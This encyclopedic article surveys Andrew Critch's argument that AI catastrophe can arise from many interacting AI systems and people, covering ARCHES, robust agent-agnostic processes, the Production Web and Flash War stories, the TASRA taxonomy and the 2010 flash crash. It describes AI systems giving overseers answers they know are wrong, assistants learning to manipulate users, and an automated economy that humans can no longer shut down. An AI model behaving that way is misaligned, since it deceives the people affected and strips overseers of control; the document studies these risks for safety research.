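# Andrew Critch's critique of dividing AI risk into misalignment and misuse

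## Misalignment, misuse and the case of many people with many AI systems

Research on how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe deals mostly with two kinds of danger. One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that differ from those of the people it serves. The other is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Since 2020, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has argued, first with David Krueger and later with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that catastrophe could also come from interactions among many people and many AI systems, with nobody mainly responsible.

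*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives an example of each danger. A hacker misuses an AI system by getting its help to attack critical infrastructure. A system is misaligned if it confidently gives its overseers answers that pass their checks but that it knows are wrong. Some writers pair misuse with "accident" instead of misalignment. An accident is any harm from an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, so the word also covers simple errors, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and crashing.

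Dividing AI risk into misalignment and misuse can miss harm that comes from a combination of AI systems, each doing what its owners asked. The division seems to cover everything because it follows from a question people ask after most disasters: did somebody want this to happen? If somebody did, it was misuse. If nobody did, people infer that an AI system did something its owners did not want, and that the remedy is a better system.

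The two-way division is still in use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, weigh the two dangers against each other and argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They discuss social factors at the end and consider good governance essential, but as a way to prevent misuse.

### What accident and misuse leave out

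Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had objected to this way of sorting risks years earlier, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They point out that "accident" and "misuse" both direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a system misbehaved or a person misused it. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain of causes often goes back much further, to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure, meaning the incentives people face and the ways a technology changes them.

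Their first illustration is the part that Europe's railways may have played in causing the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which left little room for caution even among states acting defensively. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But if this reading is right, the railways helped to cause the war even though they worked exactly as their designers intended and nobody misused them.

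AI could put similar pressure on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Better data collection and processing might let one state track another's submarines and missiles. A state that fears for its arsenal then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. The resulting war need not involve autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say this possibility deserves attention but leave open how plausible it is.

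Structure can also shape what happens to an AI system. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. This example is a weaker challenge to the two-way division than the nuclear one, because the crash was still an accident even though structure explains why it happened.

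Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking what would have happened if one actor had behaved differently. Misuse or an accident would be much less likely if the malicious user had different motives or the engineer were more careful, but a structural risk would stay about as large. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

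Their idea has since appeared in standard lists of AI risks. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, list structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. They define structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. They exclude these risks from the paper's scope because each tends to need its own remedy, and often new norms or institutions that an AI developer can hardly supply. They add that their four areas overlap. An online post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, makes a similar point and recommends treating structure as a perspective on risk, since accidents and misuse can also have structural causes.

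### Prepotent AI and human fragility

Critch is a mathematician by training and a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a former research director at the UK AI Security Institute, according to the profile *David Krueger* by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask how AI could lead to human extinction and examine 29 directions of technical research that might make extinction less likely. They focused on extinction rather than a broader idea of catastrophe because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad.

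In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger argue that most technical work on catastrophic risk has studied one AI system serving one human, and that attending only to this case can mislead. Critch similarly said in a Future of Life Institute podcast about the report that the most likely source of existential risk was the side effects of many AI systems and stakeholders competing, in areas where industry has little commercial reason to solve the problem. ARCHES describes how harm that no single actor causes could grow large enough to end humanity, but it does not attack the division into misalignment and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attack it explicitly, as does Krueger (2023) in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*.

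The account starts from a new term. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
- No group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed to try. Steering it in another direction does not count as stopping it.

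Prepotence is a lower bar than superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it, just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Critch and Krueger think an AI technology might become prepotent through similarly fast replication, great skill at manipulating human societies, or the ability to do science and engineering better than all the world's experts together. On the web page for ARCHES, Critch describes prepotence as weaker even than human-level AI. The definition also doesn't require the AI to behave roughly like a rational agent with goals, an assumption Bostrom's arguments seem to need. In the report, an "AI system" is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate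 and whoever built them, so a whole economy of machines can be prepotent.

The human fragility argument holds that prepotent AI would most likely be deadly because people can live only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure, radiation, oxygen, drinkable water and digestible food, while machines already work on the sea floor and on Mars. Prepotent AI would by definition change the Earth globally and unstoppably. Any particular way for this to cause disaster may be improbable, but human survival depends on many conditions, and the failure of one is enough. With invented numbers, if there were twenty such conditions and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, where anyone who landed would most likely die.

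The weak point of the fragility argument is the word "arbitrary". Engineers do not pick AI systems at random, and they have strong reason to build ones that keep the air breathable, since they need it too. Critch and Krueger accept this. They write that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they do not estimate how much would be enough. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex, tightly coupled systems, and they set against it the record of well-run hazardous organisations that operate for decades without incident. So the argument mainly shows what happens when nobody makes an effort to keep AI safe. Whether anybody would make that effort depends on how many people and systems are involved.

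### From one stakeholder and one system to many

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. They distinguish four kinds by whether one or many human stakeholders delegate to one or many AI systems, and the name of each kind gives the number of stakeholders first. A company or government counts as one stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person.

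- **Single/single:** one person gives work to one AI system, much as a chief executive gives responsibilities to an employee.
- **Single/multi:** a company runs a fleet of AI systems for a purpose of its own.
- **Multi/single:** a committee drawn from several institutions oversees one AI system, which might distribute electricity from power plants.
- **Multi/multi:** several companies each run AI systems that affect the others, and one company wants to know what a rival's system will do without invading the rival's privacy.

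Researchers usually call the single/single problem "alignment". Critch and Krueger prefer the term "delegation" because "aligned" becomes ambiguous as the number of people and AI systems grows. Saying that fifty AI systems are aligned could mean that each serves its own user or that their combined effect is what the users want, and the first doesn't guarantee the second.

They also doubt that single/single delegation would last long. Their multiplicity thesis holds that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives to involve more stakeholders, create more systems, or both. One stakeholder could become many because outsiders will want to own or share control of such a capable system, and because its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question. More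 systems could appear because the creators can make money by selling copies, and because other research groups, having seen what is possible, will want to build their own.

The thesis is about incentives, and a developer who kept a system secret and didn't sell it could resist some of them for a time. But software companies ordinarily make money by copying and selling their products, so it takes no special assumption to expect AI developers to do the same.

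Critch and Krueger conclude that progress on the single/single problem can do harm if understanding of the multi/multi problem lags behind. If a breakthrough made AI systems reliably obey their users, developers would have good reason to release many of them, each serving a different stakeholder. The world would immediately be in a multi/multi situation, with systems whose designers never accounted for how they would interact. Society usually corrects premature releases through experience, but it could not learn from one that caused human extinction.

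The optimistic view is that institutions equipped with obedient AI systems could coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means, as they have before. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and a community of engineers with no formal hierarchy has long governed the internet's basic protocols. The pessimistic view is that technology can advance faster than the people in charge of it can adapt. Generals in the First World War had machine guns and mustard gas but no tactics suited to them, and in 2010 the trading algorithms of competing firms produced a stock market "flash crash". Critch and Krueger also imagine that in ten years half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but pollution and violent attempts to seize power might also increase.

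The examples on the two sides differ most in how much time people had to respond. Fourteen years is long enough to negotiate a treaty, but the flash crash happened in a single day. Critch and Krueger do not predict which precedent AI will follow, but they judge it wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers. They also think pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcomes they fear.

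### Extinction without a responsible developer

Critch and Krueger classify the ways people might deploy an unsurvivable AI technology by asking about its developers. They first ask whether a single team was primarily responsible. If none was, the case is Type 1a, uncoordinated development. If one was, they then ask whether the team failed to see how powerful or how dangerous its creation was, lost control of it, or released it on purpose.

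In Critch and Krueger's example of Type 1a, Group A deploys a powerful AI system that manages an online service for developing machine-learning software. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Nobody has tried to make the combination safe, so by the fragility argument it is likely to be deadly. Some members of both groups may have seen the danger and carried on because they had incentives to, much as countries keep emitting carbon. Critch and Krueger claim only that one could argue neither group was *solely* responsible. A critic could answer that Group A is plainly at fault for deploying a system able to upgrade itself from public code, and the example still ends with one dangerous system.

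Type 2b, the economic displacement of humans, involves no such machine. The report classes it as a social condition that makes a deadly deployment more likely. The scenario begins with autonomous corporations, which idealistic people set up to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. Others follow in mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the first group with raw materials. Eventually a combination of these companies can sustain and expand an economy with no humans in it. People then have nothing the companies need, so they lose the bargaining power that trade used to give them. The machine economy as a whole has become prepotent, and its waste and use of resources endanger human life unless the leading companies agree to protect people for reasons unrelated to what people produce. No one decided to build that economy, so it is also a case of Type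 1a. Critch later developed the scenario into a story called the Production Web.

Critch and Krueger call any prepotent AI "misaligned" if humanity cannot survive it. By that definition, the machine economy is misaligned even if every company in it does exactly what its founders asked. This broad use of the word can hide how different the machine economy is from the usual picture of an AI system with the wrong goals. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" more narrowly, for an AI system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They count most of the multi/multi failures in ARCHES as structural risks, so both labels fit the same events. Critch and Krueger accept the word "misalignment" but object to the assumption that one developer or one system must be behind the disaster.

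## How catastrophe could come about with no single culprit

ARCHES described the autonomous corporations only briefly, as one entry in a list of risks. Critch expanded the idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a post on the online forum LessWrong. A world is multipolar if it has several powerful actors or AI systems, none of which dominates. In each of the post's stories, humanity dies out in such a world, and no single person, company or AI system causes the extinction.

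### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls what drives these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, which is a process that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. An agent can be a person, a company or an AI system. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler takes steps to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because, although whoever is at the front tends to choose the route and the people at the back tend to follow, different people can take the lead and the group still arrives.

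Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to pull that friend out. Critch thinks that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop a harmful process, and might even be harder than changing the structure in which they all operate. A familiar example of a harmful process is a race in which any AI company that keeps its safety standards falls behind. RAAPs can also be good, and Critch supports Clark and Hadfield's proposal for a market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks, which he regards as a process that would protect society.

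### The Production Web

In the longest of the stories, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants". The software studies a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them and even handle some conflicts between employees. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that are reluctant to use it begin to fall behind their competitors.

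Highly automated companies can negotiate and close deals faster, so those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. They form a "production web" that can run without input from companies outside it. One member develops an "engineer assistant" that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

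For a while people do well, because the companies sell them plentiful goods at very low prices. Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its exact objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of numbers that developers tuned for productive business practices early in the boom. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose their paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts offer little help, because they judge antitrust cases by harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

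Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with long-term human survival. By then people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too widespread and well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need to keep people content, so less and less of their activity benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can no longer survive.

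Critch calls this version 1a and then retells it with different agents. In version 1b, AI automates engineering first. Engineers hand their projects to a "coding assistant", some companies use it to build automated negotiators, and software that makes management decisions arrives later. In version 1c, AI again automates management first, but banks and governments resist more. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. Then some countries loosen their rules to attract production web companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries follow or fall behind. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

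Both retellings end as version 1a does. In 1c, a government that wants strict rules is in much the same position as a company in 1a that wants to keep its human managers. Either can hold out, but it will decline. Critch wrote all three versions, so their shared ending is not evidence that a real economy would go the same way. Comparing them does show which details matter to the story. Managers or engineers can be replaced first, and banks can adapt or not, as long as human institutions eventually lose track of the companies. Competition, however, stays strong in every version.

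### Competition as a control loop

Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room gets too cold. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. If a company keeps slow human managers, faster rivals take its business, and the economy as a whole continues to automate. This pressure continues however much companies produce, whereas a thermostat turns the heating off once the room is warm. Critch argues that anyone who spots such a loop can predict some features of the future, such as machines replacing people, without knowing which jobs will go first.

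The same disaster then has two explanations. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none mainly responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure gradually took control of the world away from people and finally drove them extinct. Someone who focuses on the agents will want each of them to have strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction, while someone who focuses on the process will want to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and give companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. Critch compares the two views to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradiction. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary, but adds that researchers still have to work out what level of pressure is tolerable in any given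 industry.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the RAAP concept, explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. In some markets, the relationship between producers and consumers explains more than the choices of any particular firm. The relevant questions are then whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether firms are likely to capture their regulators, and whether unions exist. Gilbert thinks the most likely path to multipolar failure runs through particular forms of market failure, and that governments might need new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. In the Production Web, the existing grounds fail because prices are low.

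### Two boards and their automated chief executives

An example with invented numbers shows how obedient AI systems can leave their owners worse off. Two rival companies each have an automated chief executive that obeys its board. Each chief executive regularly stops to check its plans with the board, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants but slows the company down. Each board now decides whether to keep the check-ins. The table shows how good each outcome is for each board, on an arbitrary scale.

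| | Board B keeps check-ins | Board B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Board A keeps check-ins** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Board A drops check-ins** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose B keeps its check-ins. A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them, because its faster company wins business from B. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. Dropping them is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both boards drop their check-ins and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it started with, even though neither chief executive disobeyed anyone.

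In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) warn that separate AI systems, or teams of people and AI systems, can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma and undo each other's efforts. The result is also a bargaining failure, in which the parties get an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have agreed on.

The example depends most on nobody being able to enforce an agreement. If a regulator could fine a board more than 1 point for dropping its check-ins, keeping them would be the better choice whatever the other board did. The example also depends on the boards choosing only once. If they faced the same choice every month, each could threaten to drop its check-ins for good as soon as the other did, and boards that cared enough about the future would keep them. This threat works less well when there are hundreds of companies, or when a board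 can't see what its rivals are doing. Finally, speed has to be worth more to a company than the guidance it gives up. A board whose check-ins took little time, or prevented expensive mistakes, would have no reason to drop them. For the Production Web to happen this way, companies across much of the economy would have to face payoffs like these for years.

### The Flash War

In another of Critch's stories, the pressure comes from military deterrence. Countries A and B each develop AI to monitor the weapons of foreign powers, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, hoping to deter the other from attacking.

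In version 1a, each country sets its system to respond automatically to any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In version 1b, each country has teams of people watch the system's output, with public instructions to retaliate in the same way if it reports an attack. A's system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack to one team, which leads to the same war. Both versions contain the same RAAP, the practice of deterring major threats with major threats, even though machines make the fatal decision in 1a and people make it in 1b.

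One could call either war an accident, and Critch agrees that more reliable detection systems would make it less likely. But a false alarm can kill everyone only if the two countries are already committed to annihilation. That commitment is also a cause of the war, and Critch notes that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call it a structural risk. "Accident" and "harmful RAAP" can therefore describe the same event, and each label suggests a different way to make it less likely. Engineers can reduce false alarms, and governments can reduce distrust and agree on ways to de-escalate.

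The two versions are less interchangeable than the versions of the Production Web. In 1b the war happens only if the people on watch obey, and someone who doubted the alarm could refuse, so putting people in the loop might lower the risk considerably even with the policy of deterrence unchanged. Critch also thinks a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to intervene, though he imagines one in which both sides reluctantly build ever deadlier robots until nobody is left.

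Critch also tells a fast version of the Production Web story, version 1d. In it, a company releases software for decentralised autonomous organisations, which find and broker deals by themselves. Within 150 days they have arrangements with almost every major company, and in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch takes no position on how quickly this could happen in reality. He thinks fast stories may be easier for computer scientists to analyse, because automated systems make more of the decisions in them.

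### The 2023 retelling

When Critch and Russell retold the Production Web in TASRA, they changed what the companies want. In the 2021 post, the companies maximise production, so a reader could reply that they are simply misaligned. In TASRA, each company's objective is a vague mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which its software learned by imitating the decisions of human business leaders. This makes the start of the story easier to believe, because companies already pursue such aims and developers could copy them without making a strange mistake. It also suggests how human survival could be left out of the objective. Business leaders presumably care about survival, but few of their everyday decisions depend on it, so software that learned from those decisions might never learn to value it.

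The ending also differs, because humanity dies out in the 2021 version, while in TASRA people still have to decide when and how to physically stop the production web. In the best case, an orderly shutdown is followed by decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, possibly including famine. In the worst case, people fight a war against the automated companies or die before they can organise a defence. The harm caused by even a successful shutdown helps explain why people would put it off. Conditions also worsen gradually, after a period in which average quality of life improved in almost every country.

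Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest other food and end up protecting the trees. They also point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies interfere with regulation. The oil industry is good evidence that an industry can resist control, but it still sells to people, whereas the production web has to be able to operate without them.

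### Would companies automate so readily?

Critch lists the "ascended economy" and "Moloch" (a name for whatever keeps a universally hated system going), both from the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, as forerunners. Alexander himself had doubted that an economy would cut people out. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could supply each other forever, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. But Alexander argued that every company exists to meet some human demand, however indirectly, because the first companies in an economy sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and so on. Nobody would have a reason to pay for a loop that served no one. He concluded that such a loop could form only by accident, but conceded that one might be enough.

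In TASRA's account, the accident could happen because automated companies prefer partners that can keep up with them, and a closed loop forms among them as a by-product of many separate deals. This depends on companies consistently choosing speed, an assumption Adam Shimi questioned when reviewing the 2021 post. Shimi called the post one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, praise that appears in LessWrong's *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, but found some of its assumptions unconvincing. Asked which ones, Shimi said that in almost all the stories, a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change, whereas real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers can revolt against a change they dislike.

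Shimi expected that more work on the stories could deal with most of these problems, and the 2023 version does include some companies that keep human workers out of idealism. They soon fall behind because they can't match their automated competitors' prices. So the story still works with some inefficient companies, provided that most customers buy whatever is cheapest. Inefficiency would still slow the process down and give boards and regulators longer to react. Competition also doesn't always lower standards. Critch himself cites policy research on past races to the top, which suggests that competitive pressure will affect industries differently.

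## Sorting AI risks by who is accountable

The Production Web is one of several stories that illustrate the taxonomy in TASRA. Critch and Russell wanted categories that would cover every way AI could harm a whole society, including harm with no single culprit. They borrowed their method from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they haven't overlooked a way for a system to fail. An engineer starts from the failure and asks a series of questions about how it could happen, and the answers to each question form the branches of a tree. If those answers cover every case, every possible failure belongs to some branch.

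TASRA's decision tree starts from harm that AI has caused on the scale of a society. Its questions are about accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

1. Is a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*.
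2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, *willful indifference*.
5. Were they acting mainly for a government? If not, it is Type 5, *criminal weaponization*, and if so, Type 6, *state weaponization*.

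### The six types

Besides the Production Web, Critch and Russell illustrate diffusion of responsibility with a free algorithm that answers questions about a person from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people. Social media posts about the arrests feed back into the algorithm, making it even harder for those people to get jobs.

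A chatbot that helps people with stress has a bigger impact than its creators expected. It does well in a six-month trial, and once it is released, more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often advises them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. The trial did not recruit groups of friends. After the release, whole groups hear the same advice, take it more seriously and decide together to quit their jobs or leave college.

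In the example of a worse impact than expected, a company with over a billion users releases an email assistant that suggests replies and privately explains them. The assistant learns from whether users send its suggestions, and it gets better feedback when its explanations make users nervous about offending someone. The company expected the assistant to have a large, good effect, but over several years much of the population becomes distrustful.

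The example of willful indifference begins similarly, with a company's automated testing system learning to gain users by making people cause problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy, and an outside auditor can't make sense of the system. For criminal weaponization, Critch and Russell imagine someone adapting delivery drone software so that the drones carry explosives. For state weaponization, they warn that drones built to fight other drones without casualties are not far technologically from drones that kill people in large numbers.

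Impacts that are bigger or worse than expected resemble accidents, since nobody wanted the harm. Critch and Russell discuss the usual alignment problem, making one AI system serve one user, under "worse than expected", so it is only part of one branch. Both kinds of weaponization are misuse. Willful indifference lies between accident and misuse, because the creators foresee harm but do not aim at it. Diffusion of responsibility fits neither category. The second, third and fourth questions are about what the creators expected or intended, and several groups building different systems for different purposes may have no shared intention.

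### Remedies for diffuse responsibility

Critch and Russell propose three remedies for harms that arise between companies. Governments would regulate algorithms, and how people interact with them, as they regulate food and drugs. One or more institutions would oversee how algorithms behave worldwide and check whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the automated part of the economy. Researchers would develop a new technical discipline to support both efforts, drawing on control theory, economics, law and political theory.

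The comparison with food uses the example of lead poisoning. No single meal contains enough lead for anyone to notice, but the damage accumulates, and regulators prevent it by testing products and requiring shops to keep legible records. Critch and Russell suggest classifying algorithms for similar tests with something like UML, a standard language for diagramming computer systems and the points where people take part in them. Companies could also be required to report their use of computing power, as they already report their use of money. If only some places adopt such rules, the rules may change where harmful algorithms run without stopping them.

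Food regulation is a better model for the email assistant than for the Production Web. An inspector can find lead in one product, but every company in the Production Web might pass an inspection of its own software. Critch and Russell accept that auditing individual companies won't be enough, so they want an institution that can see how computing systems interact across the world. They leave open who should run it, suggesting government agencies, an international organisation, a professional standards body or even the whole public. It would also need cooperation from countries that, in one version of the Production Web, compete for the companies by loosening their rules.

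### How well the tree sorts

Critch and Russell think a taxonomy should reveal new risks or suggest helpful interventions. They point out that sorting all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case but teach nothing. TASRA's first question meets this standard best, because an analyst answering it has to consider harm from several groups' systems before looking for a faulty product or a malicious user.

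The tree also assigns each harm to exactly one type, and some of Critch and Russell's own examples do not fit neatly. One team of scientists created the algorithm that predicts arrests, so that story belongs under diffusion of responsibility only if the tree's first question covers the people who use a technology as well as those who create it. The firm that wrote the delivery software meant no harm, so the drone attack is criminal weaponization only if whoever adapted the software counts as its creator. The stress chatbot causes harm because many copies give the same advice to people who know one another, but it is classed as "bigger than expected" because one team made all the copies.

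Critch's 2021 post was more flexible than the tree, since it allowed the Flash War to be both an "accident" and a "harmful RAAP". In the tree, the war could go in either of two places, depending on what counts as "the technology". If the technology is country A's malfunctioning system, the war is state weaponization, because a government built the system to threaten an enemy with destruction. If it is both countries' systems together, the war falls under diffuse responsibility, because no unified group created the combination. An analyst needs both answers, since the first points to the faulty system and the second to the relationship between the countries.

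### The flash crash of 2010

Critch and Russell give the flash crash of 6 May 2010 as a real example of diffuse responsibility. They write that trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars in minutes. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen.

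Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that the market was already volatile when a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as trading volume rose. High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first, but by 2:45 p.m. the unfilled buy orders in that market had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

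In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found from the records of individual trading accounts that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The traders who normally stood between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, far fewer than the fund wanted to sell. This supports Critch and Russell's reading, because the market could crash without the fastest algorithms malfunctioning. Critch and Russell also say that humans could step in afterwards and reverse the damage. But prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, so the crash is weaker evidence for human intervention than they suggest.

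In 2015 the US government accused an individual, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing materially to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted activating one spoofing program about 14 times on the day of the crash. While it was active, its orders made up over 20% of the sell side of the market on average. However, the facts he admitted do not mention the crash, and the spoofing charge concerned a morning in March 2014. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

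Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a draft paper also called *The Flash Crash*, consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. They studied both completed trades and the orders waiting in the market, millisecond by millisecond. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, where orders had little or no relationship to later price movements. The regulators' explanation could account for the crash without him. They could not rule out that some algorithms reacted to distant orders, but they argue that even then no one, including Sarao, could have foreseen the result. According to UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market ‘flash crash’* (2016), they worried that regulators would treat action against spoofing as a substitute for restructuring the market.

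Sarao committed fraud on the day of the crash, and Waddell & Reed chose a method of selling that ignored price. But neither created the mixture of algorithms that turned a large sale into a crash, and TASRA's first question is whether one group was primarily accountable for the technology, not whether anyone did wrong. If Waddell & Reed had sold more gradually, the market might have got through that afternoon, but it would have been just as vulnerable to the next large sale. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up available orders to slower traders who buy and sell on fundamentals. No single trader controls that ratio, so the risk meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risks, which is that the risk would have stayed about as large if one actor had behaved differently.

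### Disputes over the categories

Researchers also disagree about whether words such as "accident" and "structural" are helpful. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He dislikes "accident" because it suggests a surprise, whereas he expects reckless or negligent deployment by people who should have known better. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind safety paper, replied that "accident" can imply more blame than "structural". People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing, but a structural problem sounds like one in which no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still found "structural" often more accurate. He worried that people would otherwise just ask developers to be more careful and overlook their incentives to be less careful.

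Shah's point applies to TASRA too, since a company could use "diffusion of responsibility" as an excuse. The flash crash suggests how to resist this excuse, because investigators can hold a trader accountable for fraud and still conclude that punishing him won't make the market safe.

Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, defended the distinction between accident and misuse on practical grounds. He argued that newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone often assume somebody would want it to, so they need a term for cases where the people who switched the system on did not want that. Krueger replied that even this broad definition of an accident assumes there is one system to switch on. His reply is close to Critch's objection because it challenges the assumption that a single system is involved, as well as the assumption that someone is to blame.

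One event can also need two labels. In *Misalignment and misuse*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2020) defines misuse as harm that the people involved wanted, and misalignment as harm that the AI wanted and its creators did not. She then describes a bargain in which a man called Bob gets a great business, an AI system with values of its own gets the future, and everyone else loses. The bargain requires both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment, and Grace considers it a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. Under TASRA, Bob could be classed as willfully indifferent if he created the system and knew the risk, but that label describes only his part.

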